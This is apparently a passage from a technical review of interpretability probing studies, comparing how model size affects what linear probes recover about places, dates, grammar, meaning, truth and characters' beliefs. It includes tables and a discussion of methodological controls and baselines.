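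| Dataset | Floor | R², 7B | R², 70B | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

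For New York, the probe's score rises from 0.22 on the smaller model to 0.36 on the 70-billion-parameter model. This rise is not evidence that the larger model encodes a map of the city. Names in the dataset often include a borough or a number, and a predictor with no information about the city beyond its training examples can use these to guess locations about as well as the larger model's probe. The 95 percent confidence interval for this predictor's score is 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the larger model's score but is above the smaller model's. The larger model may score higher because its activations preserve more of the names' spelling.

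The results for world places clearly meet this test. Spelling alone explains a surprising amount of the score, but both models score far above the floor, and the larger one covers somewhat more of the headroom. The gain with size is largest on headlines, where the smaller model covers about a fifth of the headroom and the larger one more than half.

Gurnee and Tegmark also left out a whole country, state, borough or period when training the probe, then tested the probe on it. For each item, they measured the share of all items whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Guessing gives 0.5, and lower is better.

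| Dataset | Group left out | 7B, group included | 70B, group included | 7B, group left out | 70B, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.144 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.331 | 0.262 | 0.473 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.129 | 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.147 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.122 |
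| News headlines | Year | 0.258 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 0.200 |

For US places, the larger model's advantage shrinks from 0.023 to 0.004 when the probe is trained without any places from the state being tested. For New York, both models do only slightly better than guessing. For dates, most of the advantage remains. On this evidence, larger Llama-2 models probably encode dates in a more general way, but their advantage on US places depends mostly on training the probe with examples from the same state.

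### A stronger floor for the world map

Spelling is a weak description of a place name, and Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried a stronger one. Static word vectors assign each word one fixed list of numbers, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. They involve no processing of the name in context. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, so that Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different ones. On the world places that have an article vector, the results were:

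| Representation | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

Measured from the article-vector baseline, Llama-2-7B closes about half the gap to the maximum score of 1, while Pythia-2.8B, on average, closes none of it. Both models would score well above a spelling baseline. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether the two models seem to differ in how well they encode locations or in whether they encode them at all.

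The higher baseline, set by the article vectors, is arguably unfair to the language models. A language model must identify which place a name refers to, whereas each article vector already belongs to a specific place. The article vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Pythia's median distance errors are half those of the article vectors. R² can hide such an advantage on typical places because it gives heavy weight to a few very large errors.

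Most of the information the language models add is which country a place is in. Guessing the average position of the places in each country would give an R² of 0.96 to 0.97. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.35 and with true longitude at 0.23, compared with 0.20 and 0.12 for Pythia-2.8B. When Barenholtz left one continent at a time out of the probe's training data, every representation did worse than always guessing the average location. World-scale coordinates are thus linearly accessible in these models, and Llama-2-7B encodes more about them than spelling or static vectors provide. But the probe seems to learn where each region lies from its training examples, rather than reading off a map that also covers regions outside them.

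The difference in width explains almost none of the gap between the two language models. When Barenholtz reduced each model's activations to the 300 directions along which they vary most, R² fell by no more than 0.02. Training data may explain more of the gap, since Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as many tokens as Pythia.

The layers of a smaller model add much less. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used the same world places to test Pythia-160M, keeping its learned token vectors and randomising only the layers above them. The token vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers reduced it to about 0.38. By the end of the network, the trained layers did significantly better than the random ones but only slightly better than the token vectors alone. Researchers who saw a score of about 0.45 could easily credit the whole network with information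 that was already in the token vectors.

### Language proficiency in unfamiliar essays

A floor based on wording can miss subtler cues, such as the topic of an exam question. Testing on a new dataset can expose these cues. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) found this for language proficiency. They used 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. Each essay had a proficiency label on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2, with the top two levels merged. They trained five kinds of probe on seven models of 0.3 to 8 billion parameters that turn texts into vectors.

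In one test, the training and test essays came from the same mixture of collections. In the other, the researchers left a whole collection out of training and tested on it. They measured agreement with the human labels by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones; 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

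Three of the models, from the Qwen3 family, share an architecture and training data, so they give the cleanest comparison across sizes. Averaged over the five kinds of probe, their scores were:

| Model | Familiar collections, best layer | New collection, best layer | Familiar collections, average layer | New collection, average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.684 | 0.427 | 0.626 | 0.384 |
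| Qwen3, 4B | 0.705 | 0.452 | 0.661 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.712 | 0.453 | 0.643 | 0.352 |

The three-feature baseline scored 0.446 on familiar collections and 0.336 on new ones. On familiar collections, the best-layer scores rise steadily with model size. On new collections, they rise slightly between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and then level off, while the averages over all layers fall. Best-layer scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer by its test score. Across all seven models, the highest score on new collections was 0.520, from a linear probe on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

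The probes had apparently learned to use features of particular collections, such as their topics and languages. Larger models may encode those features better, which would raise their scores on essays from those collections but not on essays from others. But the baseline, which cannot detect topics directly, also fell, by 0.11, so part of the drop has another cause. Raters assigned levels differently across collections, so an essay marked B1 in one might be marked B2 in another, and even a perfect measure of proficiency would agree less well with the ratings. The result is good evidence that these probes did not find a general proficiency direction, but weaker evidence that the models have none.

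### Controls for a comparison across sizes, and what they cost

Most of the checks that these studies used are cheap compared with training a model, and several need no new labels.

| Control | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copies of every model | Scores that rise with width alone | One pass over the dataset per copy |
| The same number of inputs for every probe | Unequal numbers of weights | Possible loss of a faint signal |
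| A floor from spelling, word counts or static vectors | Labels that are predictable from the wording | Minutes of computing, plus a debatable choice of features |
| Held-out topics, groups or datasets | Cues specific to the training examples | New labels, or one extra probe per held-out group |
| Models trained on the same text | Differences in exposure to facts | A narrow choice of models |

Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so running an untrained copy of Pythia-12B on 2,000 sentences of 20 tokens each takes about 10¹⁵ operations, or ten seconds on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ per second. A hundred copies would take about a quarter of an hour, plus the time to generate the random weights and train the probes. The same test on a 66-billion-parameter model would take about an hour and a half and roughly 130 gigabytes of memory. Twenty copies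 are enough to reach a p-value just under 0.05. Researchers should say which weights they randomised. Randomising all of them tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the learned token vectors and randomising the rest tests whether the trained later layers add anything to those vectors.

Giving every probe the same number of inputs is hard to do fairly. The usual method keeps only the directions along which the activations vary most, and it is not obvious how many to keep. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) tested this on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M with nine language-understanding datasets, and found that the best number depends on how much labelled data the probe has. With plenty of data, every additional direction helped. Fewer directions worked better when some of the training labels were corrupted. These patterns did not differ systematically between the two model sizes.

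This method could also create a false negative on a small model. Xu found that a few dominant directions can mask other structure in narrow Pythia models. Keeping only the directions with the most variance would retain the dominant ones and might discard a weak encoding of truth. A researcher should therefore repeat the comparison with different numbers of directions and also report the score on the full activations.

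New labelled data usually take the most work of any control, because someone has to write or rate the new texts. Holding out groups from an existing dataset takes far less. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan needed no new essays, but they had to train nine times as many probes for each setting they tested. The groups have to differ in the cues a probe might use, so random splits of one collection can't replace them.

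The same dataset can also show whether the activations add anything to the floor. The researcher trains one probe on the simple features alone and another on those features plus the activations, then compares the gain across model sizes. Garg divides this gain by the headroom. This method counts all the new information in a model's activations even if they no longer encode spelling, whereas comparing the model's score directly with the floor would penalize that loss. It requires one additional probe per model.

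## Surveys of linguistic knowledge across model sizes

Grammar is useful for comparing models of different sizes because researchers can check without a probe whether a model distinguishes correct sentences from incorrect ones. The usual test is *BLiMP*, which Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 datasets, each with 1,000 pairs of English sentences that differ minimally, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Human judges, taken together, agree with 96.4 percent of the labels. If a model gets most pairs right, it has some information about grammar, even if a grammaticality probe fails on it.

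### One probe for 67 kinds of error

Li and Kim ran this comparison on 25 models from five families, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. All 25 models score above chance on BLiMP. For each model, they fitted a mass-mean probe to sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on every BLiMP dataset. The training sentences contain many kinds of error and do not come from BLiMP, so the probe cannot succeed by recognising BLiMP's sentence templates. The probe uses the final layer's activations at the closing punctuation mark.

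Li and Kim based their five-point margin for a successful probe on a control in which probes read the token just before the error, so they had no error to detect. Those probes scored between 2.6 points below and 1.7 points above shuffled labels. Each dataset has 2,000 test sentences and a sampling error of about 1.1 points, so low statistical power cannot explain many of the failures.

The probe succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4 percent) for Pythia-14M, on 63 (94.0 percent) for Qwen3-14B, and on at least 27 for each of the other models. Counting successes exaggerates the differences between models, because a rise from 54 to 56 percent accuracy can turn a failure into a success. Even in the five models with the strongest signal, successful probes averaged only 66.6 percent accuracy on English sentences.

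Those five models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so they include none of the three models above 10 billion. Training data probably explains some of this. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as Pythia-12B.

### Predicting the right word and noticing the wrong one

To compare probes with probabilities directly, Li and Kim also scored the probe on sentence pairs, counting how often it rated the correct sentence higher than the incorrect one. Depending on the model, the probe scored between 13.4 points lower and 6.9 points higher than the probability test. This difference correlates at 0.79 with the logarithm of parameter count, so probes mostly do worse than the probability test in small models and match or beat it in large ones.

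Scoring by pairs matters because it cancels whatever the two sentences share. Suppose grammaticality raises or lowers the probe's score by 0.5, the shared wording shifts it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the same probe then has two very different accuracies:

one sentence at a time: Φ(0.5 / √(2² + 0.5²)) = 60%

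in pairs: Φ(1 / (0.5 × √2)) = 92%

The success counts come from judging one sentence at a time, which is harder than judging pairs. The 13.4-point gap remains even when the probe is given pairs, so it is better evidence than the counts that the probe misses something in small models.

It is less clear that the probe misses an encoding of grammaticality. In the example about the girls, the two sentences are identical up to "insulted". The model's preference for "themselves" comes from the activation at "insulted", which is the same in both sentences, so no probe on that activation could tell them apart. A probe can succeed only if the model represents the error after processing "herself". A small model could be good at predicting the right word but poor at detecting a wrong one, which would be a much narrower limitation than not having learned the rule.

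A second experiment makes it unlikely that small models do worse mainly because they encode an error and then lose that information before the end of the sentence. Li and Kim took the 40 BLiMP datasets that mark where the error occurs, fitted a probe to each and tested it on all 40, once at the error and once at the closing punctuation. Fewer probes succeeded at the error than at the end, though the successful ones were more accurate. Parameter count explained 51.5 percent of the variance in success rates at the error and 59.0 percent at the end. If small models mainly lost the information after the error, size should matter much less at the error than at the end.

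The same experiment suggests another reason for the gap. Probes were more accurate when the training and test sentences contained the same type of error, and this advantage was largest in small and mid-sized models. A small model may represent agreement errors along one direction and misplaced pronouns along another, in which case a single probe fitted to a mixture of errors would underestimate what the model encodes. In larger models, one direction covers more types of error.

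### The final layer and the simple probe

Li and Kim did not search for the best layer, and they chose the mass-mean probe for its simplicity. They note that both choices lower their scores, and that Wang and colleagues (2026) reached higher accuracies with logistic probes. The choices probably lower small models' scores more than large models', which would distort a comparison across sizes. Mass-mean probes handle dominant directions worst, and Xu found such directions in the late layers of narrow Pythia models.

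Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, provide broader evidence that the final layer is a poor place to probe for some properties. They probed every layer of 25 models, from 110 million to 8 billion parameters, for two properties of a word in its sentence. These were its dictionary entry, which "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, such as the past tense that "walked" and "jumped" share.

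For English, linear probes identified inflection with 90 to 100 percent accuracy at every layer of every model. Their accuracy for word identity started at 80 to 100 percent and fell towards the final layer. It fell most in DeBERTa-v3-Large (418 million parameters), from about 90 to 30 percent. Probes with a hidden layer lost less accuracy, so late layers still contain much of the information in a form that linear probes can't recover. On Pythia-6.9B, even linear probes kept most of their accuracy.

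Li and Subramani found the same overall pattern across model sizes and architectures, but the amount of word-identity information lost in later layers varied widely between models. Probing only final layers would therefore make some models appear to encode almost nothing about which word is in the input, and comparing models at a fixed layer would confuse this variation with differences in linguistic knowledge. Their inflection result is less informative about abstract properties, because endings such as "-ed" reveal much of the answer. It does show that inflection is easy to decode from models with 124 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens of text.

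Moving the probe to a middle layer might not be enough. Li and Subramani found that one or two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variance in the middle layers of some models, which could distort a mass-mean probe there too. The most useful extension of Li and Kim's survey would be to train a logistic probe at each model's best layer. If the 13.4-point gap in small models then closed, the method would have caused the gap.

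### Probability and plausibility as alternative explanations

The probe might respond to how probable a sentence is rather than to whether it is grammatical. Li and Kim tested this by training the probe on grammatical sentences from the least probable 20 percent and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20 percent. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and would have failed on the test sentences. The largest drop in any model's average accuracy was 3.2 points, and some models improved.

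The exceptions were the smallest models, in which many probes that had succeeded now failed. Their probes may have relied partly on probability. But a signal barely above the five-point margin can also fall below it after any change to the training data, so this result does not show what those probes had detected.

Grammatical sentences are also more acceptable in a general sense, as are plausible ones. Li and Kim tested grammar probes on sentences that differed in properties such as truth, plausibility and how easily a reader can picture them. Only 11.2 percent succeeded, compared with 55.9 percent of grammar probes tested on grammar. To remove what the two kinds of property share, they took the direction φ that separates sentences by one of these other properties, or an average of several such directions, and subtracted its contribution from the grammar probe's direction θ:

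θ_new = θ − ((θ · φ) / (φ · φ)) φ

The new probes did about as well as the old ones. When Li and Kim instead subtracted the average direction of other grammar probes, accuracy fell to chance, which confirms that the subtraction can remove a signal. These results are good evidence that the larger models encode grammaticality itself. The smallest models were again affected most.

### Form and meaning in Holmes

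Grammaticality is mainly a property of form, so a similar survey of meaning could show whether more abstract properties require larger models. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 274 probing studies and then built *Holmes*, a benchmark for this purpose. The earlier studies provided little evidence about the effect of size because they had tested 72 percent of all tasks on BERT and almost never included large models such as LLaMA-2.

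The Holmes benchmark has 208 datasets covering 66 phenomena at five levels: morphology (the structure of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse (how sentences connect). The phenomena include whether a verb agrees with its subject, what role a phrase plays in an event, and whether a sentence contains a negation. Waldis and colleagues trained linear probes on the final layer of 59 models and checked the probes with control tasks.

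Scores improved with size beyond 350 million parameters, particularly for morphology and syntax. The smaller gains in semantics and discourse suggest that abstract properties are not the ones that depend most on capacity. Waldis and colleagues also found that morphology and syntax were easier to read from the activations than the other three levels. The benchmark always probes the final layer, which may have exaggerated the effect of size on morphology and syntax for the same reasons as in Li and Kim's study.

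Architecture also affected the results. Decoder models, which represent each word using only that word and the ones before it, did worse than encoder models such as BERT, which use the whole sentence. Even decoders with 70 billion parameters represented words less stably than encoders with 110 million. Adding parameters does not let a decoder use the words that come later, which is one reason to compare model sizes only within one architecture.

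Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used FlashHolmes, a version that needs about 3 percent of the computation, on newer models. They list scores for 14 example tasks. Averaged by level, the scores for the uncompressed models are:

| Level | Tasks | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
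| Morphology | 2 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Syntax | 3 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Semantics | 3 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Discourse | 3 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

At face value, average scores rise with model size at every level except morphology, and semantics gains the most in Llama but not in Qwen. Scores on individual tasks change erratically. In Qwen, the score for coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) jumps from 0.35 to 0.79 between 3 and 7 billion parameters, while both scores for bridging, a related task, fall from 0.80 to below 0.70. Oota and colleagues write that discourse scores, including those for bridging, increase substantially with size, which contradicts their own numbers.

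There are other reasons for caution. The two tasks listed under morphology test the depth and length of phrases, which are normally part of syntax. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, from different families, have identical scores on three tasks. A compressed 3-billion-parameter Qwen model matches a compressed 1.5-billion-parameter one to three decimal places on seven of the 14 tasks. This looks like an error in compiling the results, so these scores are weak evidence for any difference between form and meaning.

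### Why behavioural tests favour large models on meaning

Tests of what models answer give a much clearer difference between form and meaning. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez tested 23 models, from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, without probes or worked examples. They used BLiMP for grammar and a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. For semantics, they averaged three tests, two on whether one sentence follows from another and one on whether two questions mean the same thing. The Qwen2.5 family covers most of the size range:

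| Model | Word senses | Grammar | Semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Collado-Montañez and colleagues average scores for semantics, word senses and grammar into one measure of linguistic competence, which rises about half as fast with model size as recall of facts. They conclude that linguistic competence levels off at moderate sizes. But the three scores change with size at very different rates. When a line is fitted to each score across all 23 models, it rises by about 15 points per tenfold increase in parameters for semantics, 5 for word senses and 0 for grammar.

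Factors other than size also affect the semantic scores. OLMo-2-1B scores 0.59, above Llama-3.1-8B at 0.54, and Llama-3.2-3B scores below random guessing. A model of that size surely encodes some information about whether two questions mean the same thing, so its low score probably reflects difficulty with the test format.

BLiMP compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, whereas the tests in the other columns require the model to answer questions. Small models are often bad at answering questions even when a probe finds the relevant information. In the earlier study, for example, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched an 8-billion-parameter one under probing but not under prompting. The steep rise in semantics scores may therefore come largely from learning to answer questions.

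The flat grammar scores also help to interpret Li and Kim's survey, because the two studies share several models. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all score 0.82 on BLiMP by probability. In Li and Kim's second experiment, probes succeeded more often on the 8-billion-parameter model than on any other, and only moderately often on the 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model's final layer separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more clearly, although the model is no better at preferring the grammatical ones. Within this family, probe scores seem to reflect how grammatical knowledge is encoded more than how much of it a model has.

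Models also tend to score higher on form than on meaning when the test format stays the same. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers and collected BLiMP scores from 25 of them. Median accuracy was above 85 percent for every type of agreement, but below 75 percent for most phenomena that also involve meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to.

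This shows that rules involving meaning are harder for models, but not that learning them depends more on model size. Graichen and colleagues found that larger models and models with more training data generally score higher on average, and that models rank in much the same order on every phenomenon. If rules about meaning required a larger model and rules about form did not, the rankings should differ more between the two.

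The available evidence suggests that when models have to answer questions, their performance on semantics depends more on size than their performance on form does. Holmes does not support the same claim about what linear probes can extract, and its results weakly suggest the opposite.

### Abstract words

Larger models do no better on one kind of test of meaning. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated two psychology experiments on 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, participants list four properties or situations that come to mind for an abstract word. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the responses into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social content, and word associations.

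For each of 293 words, the first experiment measured the share of responses in each of four categories. The researchers correlated the models' shares with people's across all words, then averaged the correlations over the four categories. The best model reached 0.38, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The second experiment used different words and categories, and the best models reached 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people. Models gave more word associations and fewer responses about feelings than people did. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

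The comparison with people is somewhat harsh on the models, because the 0.97 describes agreement between averages over many people, and any one person would agree less well with that average. The lack of a trend with size is less certain than the gap, partly because developers of the closed models do not publish parameter counts and Chlapanis and colleagues had to use outside estimates. All 21 models had also been trained further after learning to predict text. Versions without this further training were moderately closer to people, so it could hide some benefit of size.

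Size did help when the researchers asked about the same kinds of content directly. They had the models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as how strongly each word relates to emotion or sound. Agreement with human ratings rose with size and reached 0.76 in the best model, compared with an estimated 0.87 between groups of people. On the 93 words that appear in both experiments, models reached 78 percent of the human level when rating and 32 percent when listing properties, so the choice of words does not explain the contrast.

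Chlapanis and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to examine activations in two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. These autoencoders are networks that represent each activation with a few active features out of thousands. For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Picking the best of many features inflates these correlations, but not enough to explain them, since the best of 10,000 unrelated features would reach only about 0.14 on 751 words. For some dimensions, the best feature matched human ratings more closely than the model's own ratings did.

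Strengthening these features also changed what the 4-billion-parameter model listed. For example, strengthening the social feature raised the share of social responses by 14.7 percentage points. The model therefore has usable information about the social side of words but does not draw on it as people do. Two models from one family are too few to show a trend with size. Searching for the same features in smaller Gemma models would test whether they weaken or disappear.

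## Probes for truth, belief and deception across model sizes

Unlike grammaticality, which depends only on the sentence, truth also depends on the state of the world. Similarly, whether a character believes a sentence depends on what the character saw, and whether its author is being deceptive depends on what the author knows. A probe for any of these three properties can fail on a small model just because the model lacks this information.

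### Truth directions in Llama-2

Marks and Tegmark (2023) provided the main early evidence that truth becomes easier to read from a model's activations as models grow. Each of their datasets contains one kind of statement, such as statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words or comparisons between numbers. They plotted each LLaMA-2 model's activations along the two directions of greatest variation.

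On the 7B model, the number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". On the 13B model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. On the 70B model, the direction was the same for both kinds of statement. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features and that larger ones linearly represent increasingly general concepts.

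The change from opposite directions to a common one could also be a gradual shift in the strength of two signals. Suppose the activation encodes whether the statement is true (t = ±1) along a direction u with strength a. Suppose it also encodes whether the first number is the larger one (f = ±1) along a perpendicular direction v with strength b. In "larger than" statements, t and f are always equal. In "smaller than" statements, they are always opposite. The differences between the class averages are then

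θ_larger = 2(au + bv),  θ_smaller = 2(au − bv)

and the cosine of the angle between them is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

| Strength of truth relative to the other signal (a/b) | Cosine | Appearance in a plot |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −0.8 | Nearly opposite directions |
| 1 | 0 | Perpendicular directions |
| 3 | 0.8 | Nearly the same direction |

The model in this example encodes truth along u in every row. When b is larger than a, a mass-mean probe trained on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. A probe trained on both kinds finds u whatever the values of a and b, because f then averages the same over true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark propose a similar explanation for city statements and their negations, where the correlation between truth and a feature such as "close association" between city and country would change sign. Training on statements together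 with their opposites improved transfer to other datasets. In LLaMA-2-13B, the truth directions for city statements and their negations went from opposite to perpendicular to aligned across the layers, so one model can show all three patterns.

A much smaller model can have a general truth direction too. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its AUROC was 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually scored false negated statements above true ones. A direction averaged over both kinds reached 0.954 on negated statements about facts not used to fit it. A researcher who trained only on affirmative statements would have concluded that this model has no general encoding of truth.

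The Llama-2 results still show an effect of size. Probes of every type transferred better on the larger models, although all three models were trained on the same amount of text. On the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly. But the comparison covers only three models from one family, and a truth direction with little variance might not have shown up in the plots of the 7B model.

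### How much of this the wording explains

Garg calculated a floor for these datasets by training classifiers on short sequences of words and letters. The floor was near chance on most of the datasets but 0.97 to 0.99 on the two number datasets. The number datasets contain every ordered pair of 45 numbers between 51 and 99, and phrases such as "than fifty" reveal which number comes second. A classifier can therefore learn the order of the numbers from the training examples, so a probe that scores 99 percent on these comparisons provides almost no evidence about the model.

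The published probes transferred between datasets much better than text classifiers did. A text classifier trained on the number comparisons got 49 percent of the Spanish translations right, compared with 97 percent for the probes. One trained on city statements and their negations got 50 percent of the negated translations right, compared with 96 to 99 percent for the probes.

Negated translations are a harder test than ordinary ones. The text classifier had little chance of transferring, since number words contain no information about Spanish vocabulary, so the comparison rules out wording but not other signals that a model might compute. The most obvious is the text's probability. Among ordinary translations, truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, and Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained only to recognise probable text also did well on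 these translations. Among negated translations the correlation is −0.89, so a probe that tracked probability would get most of them wrong.

### Facts that small models do not know

Vicidomini tested 14 models with about 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on harder facts than Marks and Tegmark had used, and measured how many of these facts each model could recall. The test sentences came in pairs that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Vicidomini read the activation at the final full stop, subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's, and took the direction along which these differences were largest. This method uses labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true". Vicidomini also trained a logistic probe on the same activations.

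On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the single direction reached an AUROC of 0.795 on statements from CounterFact and 0.656 on statements from TruthfulQA. Vicidomini attributes the difference to knowledge, describing CounterFact as facts the model often knows. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because TruthfulQA also targets common misconceptions and its statements take different forms. The model also completed only 32 percent of the CounterFact prompts correctly. On 45 pairs of common facts that the model could reproduce, the direction reached 0.938. This result fits the explanation better, but it again comes from a different dataset.

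The recall rates allow a more direct check. Suppose a model recalls a share k of the facts and separates true from false perfectly for those, but has no information about the rest. If statements about unknown facts get scores between those of the known truths and the known falsehoods, a random true statement can rank below a random false one only when both concern unknown facts, and then it does so half the time. The expected AUROC is therefore

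1 − (1 − k)² / 2

| Model | Facts recalled | Expected AUROC from recalled facts alone | Single direction | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33% | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
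| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 38% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The smallest Qwen model's score of 0.76 could reflect either a weak encoding of truth or a perfect encoding in a model that knows few facts. On 12 of the 14 models, the logistic probe scored higher than recalled facts alone would predict. The exceptions are OLMo-2-1B and Phi-2, whose low scores need another explanation, such as an encoding that the probe detects poorly.

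This calculation shows that missing facts could explain most of the low scores, but it doesn't show that they do. Vicidomini counted a fact as recalled only if the right answer appeared within eight tokens, so the test may miss facts that a model has stored. If Qwen2.5-1.5B had stored 60 percent of the facts, a perfect encoding would score 0.92, which is higher than the model's 0.85. Across all 14 models, recall and the logistic probe's score correlate at about 0.4, which is not statistically significant. Within model families the two rise together, but they also rise with model size, so recall may not be the cause.

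The single direction also did poorly on a small model when Vicidomini mixed CounterFact and TruthfulQA statements. Its AUROC on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 0.638, while the logistic probe still reached 0.841. A study that used one direction for many kinds of fact would therefore underestimate what this model encodes.

### A character's belief and the facts

Studies of belief avoid the problem of missing facts by stating all the facts in a story. They usually use BigToM, a 2023 set of short stories. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. Researchers add a statement about the milk, then train one probe to predict whether the statement is true and another to predict whether Noor believes it.

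| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

If "yes" is coded as +1 and "no" as −1, Noor's belief is the product of whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap. As with disc colour in Othello-GPT, a linear probe can read her belief only if the model has combined the two values.

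Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained such probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using the output of each attention head at the final token. Probes on many heads, in all but the earliest layers, predicted whether the statement was true. Most did no better than guessing at the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80 percent accuracy. Picking the best of many heads inflates the top score somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a 30-point gain over guessing. This 7B model therefore seems to combine what happened with what the character saw.

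Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. The unmodified Mistral model answered 95 percent of questions correctly when the character's belief was true and 33 percent when it was false, so its answers mostly matched reality.

| Change to the activations | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Add a random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
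| Add the direction for the character's belief | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Add the direction for "believed but false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The direction that best predicted the character's belief had no more effect than a random one. The direction that helped came from a probe that sorted statements into four groups, by whether they were true and whether the character believed them. This direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs but somewhat reduced it on true ones, so part of its effect may be to make the model contradict reality more often.

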